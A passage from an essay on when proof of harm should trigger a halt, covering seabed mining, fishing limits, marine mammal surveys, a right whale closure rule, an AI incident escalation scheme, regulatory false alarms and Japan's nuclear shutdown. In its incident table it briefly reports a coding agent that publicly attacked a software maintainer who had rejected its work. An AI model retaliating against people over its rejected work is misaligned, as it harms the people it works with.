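The limit is a political choice that no measurement can settle. Dunstan and colleagues rule out a limit of 1, since losing everything would clearly be serious harm, and they note that mining cannot proceed unless some harm is acceptable. Biologists can help with the choice in between, for example by showing how small a population can get before it stops replacing itself. But governments have not decided whether the world should give up 10% or 40% of a habitat in exchange for metal.

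### What test mining has shown

The assumption of total loss is pessimistic for some animals and about right for others. In 2022 The Metals Company ran a mining trial in the Pacific that collected more than 3,000 tonnes of nodules. Eva Stewart and colleagues, whose work the company funded, reported in 2025 that two months after the trial the machine's tracks held 37% fewer small sediment-dwelling animals and 32% fewer species. Where only the sediment cloud had settled, the number of animals had not fallen, but the mix of species had changed.

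Under the CSIRO formula, a loss of 37% per mined square would never reach a limit of 0.5, even if the company mined all 100 squares and nothing recovered. For animals that live on the nodules, mining a square destroys almost all of them there, so mining would have to stop at about 50 squares. Dunstan and colleagues would track each receptor separately and stop mining when the most vulnerable one reached its limit, so a great deal depends on who chooses the receptors.

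In two older tests, seabed life had not fully recovered decades later. In 1989 German researchers dragged a plough across a patch of seabed off Peru. Erik Simon-Lledó and colleagues found that animals that filter food from the water were still scarce in the plough tracks 26 years later. Daniel Jones and colleagues returned to the site of a 1979 mining test in the Pacific after 44 years and found the tracks still visible. Some animals had begun to come back, including a few large ones that live fixed to the seabed, but many groups had not recovered.

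The FAO's fishing guidelines suggest that damage can count as temporary if recovery takes no more than 5 to 20 years. By that standard, the damage inside the tracks is long-lasting. Jones and colleagues found little lasting effect from the sediment that had settled nearby. But the test was tiny compared with a commercial mine, and a sediment cloud that does little harm after a few days of work may do more after 20 years.

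### Setting limits on mud, noise and poison

Sediment is also a problem for the CSIRO method. Dunstan and colleagues count a square as lost if mining affects it in any way, but somebody has to decide how much drifting mud counts as an effect. The sediment reading in the first section's invented case raised the same difficulty, which a binding limit in milligrams per litre would have settled, at least in principle.

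In November 2022 the Council decided that the Authority should develop such limits. The International Seabed Authority's *Development of Environmental Threshold Values* describes the plan, which includes early-warning levels and a maximum level of acceptable harm. An expert group started work in 2023 on toxicity, cloudy water and settling sediment, and underwater noise and light. Its draft report proposes methods and indicators for setting future limits and identifies gaps in knowledge. A public consultation on the draft closed on 2 November 2026. The Legal and Technical Commission will now consider the responses and make recommendations to the Council, so binding limits will still take some time.

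Delegates at the July Council meeting disagreed more about whether the science was ready than about the aim. The African Group wanted measurable limits tied to mandatory responses, including suspension. Brazil worried that there was too little scientific information for some limits, and thought precaution should guide the work in those cases. Ireland asked for further limits on biodiversity and habitat loss.

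Ireland had identified the most important omission, which is the removal of the nodules themselves. This is the most certain effect of nodule mining, but the expert group's three topics are all pressures that spread from the machine. A mine could keep its mud, noise and poison within every limit and still strip the habitat from its whole lease. The CSIRO method addresses this loss, so both approaches are needed.

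### A moratorium, or an American licence

By the end of July 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin counted 46 countries in favor of a moratorium or precautionary pause on deep-sea mining. They argue that scientists know too little about the ecosystems, and that governments should not permit mining until they can make an informed decision. Environmental groups add that the damage would probably be irreversible. A pause also has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to define serious harm first.

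But ending a moratorium "until knowledge gaps are filled" would still require a definition of serious harm. Some governments have tried to write the conditions for ending it into the mining code. One draft clause would forbid mining until scientific evidence demonstrates that it will not cause significant and harmful changes to the marine environment. Most delegations did not regard the proposed versions of this clause as a basis for consensus. Such a clause would move the burden of proof to the people who want to mine, but "significant" would remain vague.

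The contractors answer that seabed mining would do far less damage than mining on land, and that the world needs the metals for renewable energy and defence, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). In terms of the break-even formula, they are saying that a halt would cause environmental harm as well as commercial losses. This is a legitimate point, but it depends on seabed metal replacing metal from land instead of adding to it. A study that the conservation group Oceans North cited at the Council suggests that some replacement might happen, since it estimates that producers on land would lose $1.9 billion in a peak year of seabed mining. But if those losses came from lower prices while producers dug as much as before, mining on land would do no less damage.

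The July meeting settled neither question. Mongabay reports that the Council again failed to finish the code and will resume negotiations in March 2027. The Council also gave Nauru Ocean Resources, a subsidiary of The Metals Company, another five years of exclusive exploration rights in the Pacific, even though a sister company was seeking American permission to mine in the same areas.

The United States never joined the treaty. In 2025 The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) for permits under a 1980 US law. Other governments dispute whether such permits are lawful on the international seabed. The Authority opened an inquiry into whether the company was breaching its exploration contracts, and two of the company's subsidiaries challenged the procedure before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. On 18 July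 the tribunal ruled that the inquiry could continue if the Authority respected the subsidiaries' right to due process. NOAA had not yet decided on the permits. American officials told the Council that their public notices only recorded applications and did not signal approval.

Under the American law, NOAA must find before issuing a licence that the work cannot reasonably be expected to have a "significant adverse effect" on the environment. This wording is very close to the Authority's definition and leaves the same questions open. A company with an American licence would presumably also deny that the Council's emergency orders applied to it, in which case even a perfect definition of serious harm would be of little use to the Authority.

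### Coral and sponge in the net

Fishing authorities have already set limits, in kilograms, on how much coral or sponge a vessel can bring up before it must stop fishing in that spot. In December 2006 the UN General Assembly asked regional fisheries bodies to protect cold-water corals, sponge beds and similar habitats on the high seas. As part of this, bottom-fishing vessels, especially trawlers, which drag heavy nets along the seabed, were to stop fishing wherever they came across such a habitat and report it. The regional bodies turned this into "move-on rules", which apply when the gear brings up more than a set amount of coral or sponge.

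| Regional body | Catch that triggers the rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization | 7 kg of sea pens (feather-shaped soft corals), 60 kg of other live coral or 300 kg of sponge in one haul | Vessel moves at least 2 nautical miles |
| North East Atlantic Fisheries Commission | 30 kg of live coral or 400 kg of live sponge in one trawl haul | Vessel moves at least 2 nautical miles |
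| Antarctic commission (CCAMLR) | 10 litres or kilograms of coral, sponge and similar animals on a stretch of line with up to 1,000 hooks | Area within 1 nautical mile closes to all vessels |

These rules are clear. A crew member can weigh the catch in minutes, and no one has to debate whether the harm is serious. Yet skippers in the North Atlantic have reported very few hauls above the limits.

There are innocent explanations for a clean record. Coral tears nets, so skippers have a reason to avoid it, and the regional bodies have closed many of the places where surveys found the most coral. A much less comforting explanation is that there may be little coral left to catch on grounds that fleets have trawled for decades.

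The most serious problem with move-on rules is that a trawl is designed to catch fish, so much of the coral it breaks stays on the seabed or falls through the mesh. Peter Auster and colleagues raised this objection in 2011. In an experiment in the Gulf of Alaska, J. Lincoln Freese and colleagues examined the seabed after a single trawl pass and found that it had damaged 67% of the vase sponges in its path. If a net brought up 5% of the coral it broke, a vessel could break nearly 1,200 kg of coral, stay just under the 60 kg limit, and keep fishing in the same place.

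The North Atlantic bodies began with limits of 100 kg of coral and 1,000 kg of sponge and have since lowered both, effectively conceding that the first limits were too high. In the South Pacific, the regional body set a limit of 250 kg for stony corals in 2019 and reduced it to 80 kg a year later. Officials there had based the limit on the upper end of past catches, so they expected few hauls to exceed it. They meant the rule as a backstop, to reveal where the maps used to choose closed areas were wrong. A high limit is reasonable for that purpose, as long as nobody mistakes it for the main protection.

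The Antarctic rule shows that a low limit can work. It applies to longlines, which also leave most of what they damage on the bottom, but the 10 kg limit is low enough that vessels do reach it, and the commission has closed dozens of small areas as a result. Closing the area matters as much as the limit, because on established grounds in the North Atlantic, a vessel that hits coral moves on, but another can usually fish in the same place the next day.

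Move-on rules and the CSIRO method differ most in what they assume when nobody has examined the seabed. Move-on rules treat a trawler as having done no harm until enough coral arrives on deck, while the CSIRO method treats a mining company as having destroyed everything in its path until the company shows otherwise. Move-on rules also apply to each haul separately, so a vessel can stay under the limit every time and still clear a reef over a season. British Columbia's trawl fleet has had a cumulative limit since 2012. The vessels share an annual allowance of 4,500 kg of coral and sponge, divided into individual quotas, and a skipper who runs out must obtain more quota from someone else or stop bottom trawling.

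## Can proof arrive before the harm is done?

A limit on coral in kilograms works because the crew can weigh the coral within minutes, but many other harms take years to measure. People who want proof of serious harm before a halt usually assume that it will come while a halt can still do some good. Whether it does depends on how quickly the evidence builds up compared with the damage, which biologists who count whales have studied in detail.

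### What surveys miss

Statistical power is the chance that monitoring will detect a change that is really happening. Suppose biologists survey a whale population twice, and each estimate has a typical error of about 30%, which is ordinary for whales. By convention they report a decline only if the drop is so large that a stable population would produce it less than 5% of the time. If the true population falls from *N*₁ to *N*₂, then

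power = Φ( ln(*N*₁/*N*₂) / (σ√2) − 1.645 )

Here σ is the error of one survey (0.3), the √2 accounts for error in both surveys, and 5% of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average. If the population has halved, the power is about 50%, so the biologists would miss the decline about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the decline, the usual target, they would have to wait until the population had fallen by 65%.

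If they lowered their standard of proof to accept a 20% chance of a false alarm, their chance of noticing a halving would rise to 79%. The inspector in the first section faced the same trade-off.

In 1993 Barbara Taylor and Tim Gerrodette applied this reasoning to the vaquita, a small porpoise that lives only in the northern Gulf of California and drowns in gillnets. They calculated that the chance of detecting a decline dropped as the population shrank, and was unacceptably low at the vaquita's estimated population size. Proof is therefore hardest to get for the animals most endangered by waiting for it, and Taylor and Gerrodette concluded that detecting a decline should not be a condition for protecting a rare species. They also re-examined a study that had reported the northern spotted owl population to be stable. If the owls had been declining by 4% a year, the study would have had at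 most a 64% chance of detecting it, and probably closer to 13%.

Surveys eventually proved the vaquita's decline, from about 570 animals in 1997 to about 60 in 2015, the year Mexico banned most gillnets in the area. Only about ten are left. Illegal fishing continued after the ban, so late proof was not the only problem.

In 2007, Taylor and other colleagues calculated how often a standard test at the 5% level would fail to detect any decline if each population of marine mammals in US waters halved within 15 years. A decline that large would be enough for the law to class a population as depleted. They based the calculation on the frequency and precision of recent surveys.

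| Animals | Share of such declines that surveys would miss |
|---|---|
| Seals and sea lions counted on land | 5% |
| Polar bears and sea otters | 55% |
| Large whales | 72% |
| Dolphins and porpoises | 78% |
| Beaked whales | 90% |
| Seals that live on ice | 100% |

In the *Winter* case, the US Navy cited 40 years of sonar training without a documented injury to a marine mammal. The figure for beaked whales suggests that a clean record may mean little for animals that people rarely see, although Taylor's team studied whole populations and the Navy was referring to individual injuries. Low statistical power doesn't show that sonar harms whales, either.

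Later work by White, Schakner and colleagues found the same weakness. *Detecting population trends for US marine mammals* reviewed official reports on 244 populations and found that 80% had no assessment of whether numbers were rising or falling. It then divided long survey records for three well-studied populations, of killer whales, belugas and humpbacks, into shorter pieces to see how often a piece showed the same trend as the whole. Biologists needed about seven surveys over more than ten years to find the trend reliably. The official recommendation of three estimates over at least ten years was seldom enough.

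More surveys would help, but some of the delay is biological. If noise or hunger makes whales breed less, the effect on their numbers may take many years to appear, according to the review *Methods for Monitoring for the Population Consequences of Disturbance in Marine Mammals*.

American regulators have a partial way around this problem, which is to limit deaths without waiting for a decline. White and colleagues explain the formula:

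allowable deaths per year = *N*min × ½*R*max × *F*r

*N*min is a cautious estimate of the population, *R*max is its fastest possible growth rate (4% a year by default for whales), and *F*r is a safety factor, normally 0.1 for endangered species. Using half of *R*max, the formula allows human causes to kill 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 2 animals a year from an endangered population of 1,000 whales. Counting deaths is usually quicker than detecting a trend, but it misses harms that don't leave bodies in nets. The formula allowed 11,295 deaths a year among northern fur seals in the eastern Pacific, yet the population was declining, perhaps for reasons unrelated to fishing.

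### A safety margin for fish stocks

Fisheries scientists also work with imprecise counts, but they have built the imprecision into the trigger. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises governments around the North Atlantic, sets a danger level called B_lim for many stocks. Below this weight of spawning fish, there is a high risk that the stock will produce fewer young. Because the estimate of the stock may be too high, caution begins at a higher level, B_pa:

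B_pa = B_lim × exp(1.645σ)

In this formula, σ is the uncertainty in the stock estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale. Magnusson explains in *Bpa from Blim* that comparing a stock with B_pa shows whether scientists are at least 95% sure that it is above B_lim. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% because 95% of a bell curve lies below a point 1.645 standard deviations above the average. When σ is 0.2, the multiplier is exp(0.329), or 1.39, so the margin is 39%, and it rises to 93% when σ is 0.4. Worse data therefore leads to earlier restrictions, which gives a fishing fleet some reason to help scientists improve the data.

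The whale calculation uses the same 1.645, but there it works against caution, because the biologists must be confident of a decline before they report one. ICES must instead be confident that the stock is safe before it advises normal fishing.

ICES's *Whiting (Merlangius merlangus) in divisions 7.b–c and 7.e–k* (2025) gives a B_lim of 36,571 tonnes and a B_pa of 50,818 tonnes for this relative of cod in the Celtic Sea and western English Channel. If officials had to be 95% sure that the stock was already below B_lim before acting, they would have to wait until the estimate fell to about 26,300 tonnes, roughly half of B_pa.

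A fishery can stay open, with less fishing, after its stock falls below B_pa. ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) sets a trigger level below which fishing pressure should fall in proportion to the stock, so a stock at 80% of that level should get 80% of the usual pressure. The trigger is normally B_pa when scientists lack the data to calculate a separate level. ICES advises zero catch when even a complete stop would not bring the stock back above B_lim by the end of the forecast, or when the forecast is too unreliable to use.

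The whiting record also shows how a safety margin can fail. ICES estimates from 2025 show that the stock fell below B_pa in 2016 and below B_lim in 2017, measured against the current reference levels, which date from 2021. At the time, however, ICES raised its advised maximum catch from 19,076 tonnes for 2016 to 25,125 tonnes for 2017. It first advised zero catch for 2024, when the stock was less than a third of B_lim. Boats catch whiting along with other fish, and governments still allowed a catch of 4,718 tonnes that year.

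The formula allows for estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the whiting assessments have tended to be too high, and a margin based on σ doesn't correct for that. The σ of 0.2 is also a default, not a measurement of past error in the whiting estimates.

ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) put the Northeast Atlantic mackerel stock above both levels and advised a catch of up to 576,958 tonnes. A year later the stock was below both and the advised catch was down to 174,357 tonnes, according to the Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025). ICES (2025) attributed the 70% cut to a shrinking stock, a lower advised fishing pressure and a revised assessment that changed its view of the stock, so the 2024 estimate may have been too high.

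A margin still gives earlier warning than waiting for proof would, but it is only as good as the estimate it protects.

### Closing the ground when a whale appears

The North Atlantic right whale population was about 384 in 2024, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada continues strong protections for endangered North Atlantic right whales* (2026). For a population that size, the American formula allows about 0.8 deaths a year. A single death in fishing rope exceeds that limit, and people may never find the body. Richard Pace and colleagues estimated in 2021 that only 36% of the right whales that died between 1990 and 2017 were found.

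Canada closes fishing grounds before any whale is caught in fishing gear. Under Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 fishery management measures* (2026), officials close about 2,000 square kilometres to lobster, crab and other untended gear for 15 days after a single right whale is seen from a plane or boat or heard through an underwater microphone. This applies in the Gulf of St Lawrence, the Bay of Fundy and certain other important habitats. Elsewhere, officials decide case by case, giving special weight to a group of three or more whales or a mother with a calf.

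Under Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026 Fisheries management measures to protect North Atlantic Right Whales* (2026), crews get at least 48 hours to remove their gear. Another detection in the first eight days does not change the closure, but one between days 9 and 15 extends it by 15 days. In the Gulf from 1 June, a detection between days 9 and 15 instead closes the area until 15 November. Officials need two survey flights that find no whales before they can reopen a ground, so it stays closed if bad weather keeps the planes down.

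The rule is looser in shallow water. Closures there last seven days after the latest detection and end even without a flight to check for whales. Crews that use fewer and weaker ropes can keep fishing after a single whale appears, but not after three whales or a mother and calf.

On 1 June 2026, the first day of the season-long rule, Fisheries and Oceans Canada closed nine grid squares in the Gulf until mid-November because of a repeat detection, according to its notice (2026). The department's list of notices shows that it lifted all remaining closures in the Gulf on 13 November.

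This risk trigger has a very clear test, because officials can establish that a whale is present far sooner than they could establish that a rope has hurt it. It also relies on knowledge from earlier harm, so nobody has to prove again each spring that ropes kill whales. Canada introduced these closures in 2018, after people found 12 dead right whales in its waters in 2017.

Most of the closures probably prevent no harm, since many whales would have swum past the traps safely. The population seems to be stabilising after years of decline, but Canada also limits the speed of ships in much of the Gulf, so nobody can credit the closures alone.

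### Ten AI incidents

Some AI dangers also give an early sign, but the company that notices it may never see the harm. For example, a developer may detect that someone has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The thief can then run the model on their own computers, where the developer will not see what they do with it.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, studied which incidents get attention before it is too late. They wrote a scheme for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, with eight steps:

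1. Check whether AI helped cause the incident.
2. Set aside anything outside the scheme's scope, such as military uses that regulators have excluded.
3. Escalate at once if a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone stole model weights, or if the developer lost control.
4. Group the incident with earlier ones that have the same root cause.
5. Rate the harm on a five-level scale.
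6. Ask whether containing it requires countries to cooperate.
7. Ask whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Look for a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

They then applied the scheme to ten incidents. It escalated five, raised an alert (sharing information or offering help) for two, and discarded three.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked spies using Claude Code; mass sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; Russian-funded influence campaigns; websites planting Russian disinformation in AI training data |
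| Alert | An AI agent platform that exposed its database; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

Escalating an incident requires less evidence than halting an activity, because it only means telling governments about the danger and asking them to work together.

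If a model helps someone plan a biological attack, the developer may find the conversation in its records but will not see any victims, while a hospital might see the victims without knowing that a model was involved. Most AI reporting rules nevertheless apply only after actual harm. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado warn that by the time someone confirms the harm, it may be too late to intervene.

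Gomez and colleagues would act before harm when three conditions hold together:

- there is little time to intervene;
- without action, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable;
- no single party can see both the danger developing and the harm that results.

The second condition requires a high probability of harm, whereas an ordinary risk trigger requires only that harm be plausible. It is therefore close to what supporters of a harm trigger want. The scheme makes this judgement in advance, for whole categories of event. A developer that discovers a theft does not have to estimate what this particular thief will do, because stolen weights were already judged serious enough in the third step.

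The model for this is the World Health Organization's list of diseases that governments must always report. As Gomez and colleagues describe it, one case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza is enough to require a report. The comparison works well for reporting, since a single case is easy to miss and an epidemic is hard to stop. But nobody has a record of what stolen model weights do that is similar to doctors' long records of smallpox. The duty to report a case also leaves open how a government should respond, so the analogy gives weaker support for making the third step trigger a shutdown.

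Even the early step needs some evidence. The alleged ricin plot involved a biological toxin, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, so the scheme excluded the case. Gomez and Machado add that intelligence agencies and journalists found some state influence campaigns that had left no trace in any developer's systems.

### Harms with no beginning

A trigger that depends on an event is badly suited to slow harms, which may never produce one. At the peak, people used Grok to make about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. One image might rate as moderate on the five-level scale, but millions together were plainly severe. The fourth step deals with such cases by counting related incidents together, an idea Gomez and colleagues took from EU financial rules that make banks add up computer failures with the same cause.

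Psychological harm is a harder case. OpenAI reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some would have been ill without a chatbot, and nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the chatbot made the difference. The harm also has no clear start or end. If the current level is enough to trigger escalation, the scheme will be triggered constantly and people will learn to ignore it, but a higher threshold would miss one of the risks the scheme was written to catch.

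Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do when fraud losses rise above an agreed tolerance. With half a million cases a week, even a rise of a few per cent would stand out from random variation. But the same thing would have to be measured every time, and OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on different, overlapping kinds of harm, so far only in one-off studies rather than as continuous data. Setting a tolerance also means accepting the starting level, so if chatbots are already doing serious damage at a steady rate, the tolerance will not be exceeded.

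The test is weak evidence that the scheme works. Gomez and her team designed it, chose the incidents, and judged which results were correct. Ten cases can reveal a gap in a rule but are too few to establish how often the rule would miss a real danger or raise a false alarm. Two of the ten overlap, because the same Russian disinformation network appears in both. The team acknowledges that ten incidents cannot cover every risk and that other assessors might judge the cases differently.

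The scheme normally requires a severity rating of level 4 before harm alone can escalate an incident. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm escalated at this step, although neither reached level 4 in any category when they applied the scale's numerical definitions. Two of the five escalations therefore seem to depend on the team's own judgement that the harm was severe. Most people would agree that the deepfakes did severe harm, but an official who followed the written scale might not have escalated them.

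### When proof comes soon enough

Waiting for proof is sometimes perfectly sensible. The damage done before a halt takes effect is roughly

damage = rate of harm × (time to detect it + time to decide + time to stop)

Suppose a company updates a customer-service chatbot and it starts promising refunds of the wrong amount. Complaints arrive within hours, the company withdraws the update that afternoon, and it can correct the payments. Waiting for proof of harm costs the company a day of bad refunds, but it doesn't have to delay every update that someone worries about. Proof would take much longer for a whale population that falls by 5% a year. If biologists need ten years to detect the decline and officials need two more to act, 46% of the whales will be gone by then.

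Waiting for proof of serious harm therefore works best when the harm appears quickly, is easy to see and can be undone. Anthropic detected the Chinese-linked spying campaign early enough to disrupt it, but nobody could take back any secrets the spies had already copied. According to the 2007 study, surveys would miss only 5% of steep declines among seals that biologists count on land, so demanding proof is much more reasonable for them than for beaked whales.

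Most supporters of harm triggers would accept less than 95% confidence, which shortens the delay when some data exist. A lower standard doesn't help when nobody has done the surveys, or when a developer sees a dangerous event but cannot follow what happens next.

Regulators could test the claim that proof will come in time before they rely on it. An operator that wants to continue until someone proves harm could state in advance how large a loss its monitoring would probably detect, and how long detection would take. The two imprecise whale surveys, for example, would probably not detect a 5% annual decline until about 20 years had passed and two-thirds of the animals were gone.

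## How often are precautionary halts mistaken, and what do they cost?

A regulator who won't wait 20 years for whale surveys to show a decline has to act on weaker evidence, and will sometimes stop an activity that was doing no harm. Critics who say that precaution paralyses decisions expect such mistakes to be common. Supporters think they are rare and the losses usually small. Several researchers have tried to check these claims against the record of past regulation.

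### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies, all of them about officials who had ignored early warnings. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, needless regulation, but got no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 sequel. They searched books, articles and websites, and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called needless regulation, most of them from a few works.

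Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had taken mandatory measures against a suspected risk and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization (WHO), then by national agencies, and used individual journal articles if there were no such reviews.

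| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The science is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated | 11 | Fears that the MMR vaccine causes autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Of the four false alarms, only the one over food irradiation, which kills bacteria and insects, stopped an activity. In 1968 the US government withdrew permission to irradiate tinned bacon, after studies in which animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved no new uses until the 1980s, by which time a WHO review had found irradiated food safe. In the other three cases, American officials had extra maize planted in 1971 because they feared a blight, vaccinated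 people in 1976 against a flu epidemic that never came, and required a cancer warning on saccharin in 1977.

US agriculture officials estimated that irradiating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner reply that cleaner farms and factories could prevent much of the same food poisoning. Many consumers also refused to buy irradiated food after it became legal, so the halt was not the only reason for the lost savings.

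Hansen and Tickner's evidence is too weak to show that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses, as they conclude. They upheld four of the 88 accusations of false alarm, but nobody knows how many precautionary measures the critics had to choose from, and a needless rule that no critic wrote about would not be on the list. The agency's misses are not a fair comparison either, because its editors had picked them as examples of failure.

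The share of false alarms depends heavily on how the unsettled cases turn out. Without the last three kinds of mistaken accusation, the table has 64 cases, of which four (6%) are false alarms and 32 are unsettled. If all 32 eventually turned out to be needless regulation, 36 of the 64 would be false alarms, or 56%. That upper limit is very unlikely. Cases can also stay unsettled for decades, because harmlessness is hard to prove. At the time of the review, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic.

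In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) criticized the criteria for "real" risks used in an earlier article on the same 88 cases, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). He objected that the article counted risks as real on grounds such as a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumptions or the lack of a known safe dose. He argued that by such criteria, even a risk that does not exist could count as real.

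The full list gives some support to this complaint. It classes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring the FDA regards as generally safe, as a real risk. It also places the iron-ore waste in Lake Superior among the cases where critics had considered only part of the risk. The fear that Duluth's drinking water would cause cancer was probably a false alarm, though the plant's dust was a separate danger. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that there are few genuine false alarms.

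Whether regulators act too readily depends on how much their mistaken halts cost compared with the harm that the other halts prevent, so even a perfect count of the mistakes would not settle the question. In the break-even example, the policy saved money even though 50 of every 51 halts were false alarms. A regulator with hardly any false alarms may be demanding too much evidence, and Hansen and Tickner suspect that regulators have concentrated on avoiding false alarms.

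Mistaken precautions can kill people. In early 1976 a new flu virus, similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918, infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey, one of whom died. The government vaccinated 40 million people, then suspended the programme after reports that some of them had developed a rare nerve disease. By mid-December 107 cases of the disease had been reported, six of them fatal. Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision to vaccinate was unreasonable, given what scientists knew. But one government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, and the committee never properly discussed the idea.

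### Japan without nuclear power

A much larger estimate of deaths comes from Japan. After the meltdown at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011, reactors across the country shut down, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more imported fuel, and electricity prices rose by up to 38%. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) asked whether people had died because they could not afford to keep warm.

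The economists used monthly records from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Some regions had depended on nuclear power for 44% of their electricity and others had barely used it, so prices rose by different amounts and at different times. This let them separate the effect of prices from national changes that affected every city.

Neidell and colleagues combined three estimates. First, a 10% rise in price reduced households' electricity use by about 3%, after a delay of up to two months. Second, each hour below freezing raised a city's monthly death rate by 0.028%, compared with an hour at 15 to 19°C. Third, a 10% rise in price increased the effect of a freezing hour by about 0.01 percentage points, roughly a third of its usual size. From these, they estimated that higher electricity prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities from 2011 to 2014. Those cities have 28% of Japan's population,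 so on the same assumptions the national figure would be over 4,500.

Cold homes plausibly kill people, and the extra deaths were from heart and circulatory disease, which cold is known to worsen. The size of the effect is less certain. Prices had a clear effect only below 0°C, and most Japanese cities are rarely that cold. Sapporo, in the far north, had about 2,000 freezing hours a year, while cities in the Tokyo region averaged 43. Many northern homes also burn kerosene, so electricity prices should affect them less. The effect persisted when the economists left out the northern regions, which supports the finding, but the national figure still depends on the assumption that the rest of Japan has the same weather and reacts to prices in the same way.

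The shutdown also did not cause the whole rise in prices. Prices rose by 14% even in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, in a period when oil was expensive. If part of the rise elsewhere had the same cause, the shutdown caused fewer deaths than estimated. But the estimate leaves out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would raise the total.

In *Energy Saving May Kill*, He and Tanaka (2023) studied the government's energy-saving campaigns and found that incentives other than price explained most of the reduction in electricity use. They found that the campaigns increased deaths mainly on extremely hot days, when people did without air conditioning, whereas Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices in hot weather. The two findings are compatible, since people may respond to appeals in summer and to bills in winter. But other researchers found that heat-related deaths fell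 after the earthquake, so the summer effect is disputed.

The 4,500 figure should be compared with deaths from the accidents that might have happened if the other reactors had kept running, because the shutdown could not prevent the accident that had already happened. People most often compare it with deaths from that accident instead. One projection puts the eventual deaths from radiation at 130, and about 1,232 people had died as a result of the evacuation by March 2015. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that the shutdown had caused "more harm than good", a claim that the 2021 version rightly dropped.

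If another accident would also have killed about 1,360 people, the shutdown saved lives on balance only if it prevented more than three such accidents in four years, which is hard to believe. If the worst case was an accident near Tokyo that killed 100,000, the chance of one over the same period would have to exceed 4.5% for the shutdown to save lives on balance. That still seems high for reactors that had run for decades, though Fukushima had just given people a reason to distrust the old safety estimates. Judged by deaths alone, the full shutdown seems to have done more harm than good unless the remaining reactors were very dangerous. A halt limited to the reactors most exposed to earthquakes and tsunamis would probably have done far less harm.

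### Ten days without a vaccine

A short halt to answer a clear question can do much less harm. On 13 April 2021 the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that American clinics stop giving Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine because six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain within two weeks of their injections (Schuchat and Marks, *Joint CDC and FDA statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine*). One of them had died (Whooley, 2021, *FDA, CDC lift pause on J&J COVID-19 vaccine*).

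Clinics had given more than 6.8 million doses, so the reported rate was below one in a million. The signal was stronger than that rate suggests because the women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. Clots with low platelets are an unusual combination, and regulators abroad had seen it after a similar vaccine.

The pause ended after ten days, on 23 April, according to the CDC (2021). By then the FDA had confirmed 15 cases, all in women under 60. The two agencies decided that the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks for all adults, and allowed its use to resume with a warning about the clots. Officials also used the ten days to tell doctors how to recognise the condition, which needs unusual treatment, and this was useful regardless of what they decided about the vaccine.

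About 1.6 million more people would have received the vaccine during the pause if its use had continued at the average rate since early March. Many could get a different vaccine instead, so the direct loss was small. The bigger worry was that the pause would frighten people away from all vaccination. The number of Americans vaccinated each day peaked in the same week and then declined. A decline was likely even without the pause, because most of the people keenest to be vaccinated had already had a dose, but critics took it as proof that the pause had frightened people away.

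Surveys by KFF, an American health research organisation, suggest that the damage was mostly to confidence in the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. In late April fewer than half of adults were confident it was safe, compared with about two-thirds for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. About a fifth of unvaccinated adults said the news had changed their minds in some way, but the overall share who had been vaccinated or wanted to be soon did not fall. Surveys measure intentions, though, and some people who had planned to have the single Johnson & Johnson dose may never have got a different vaccine.

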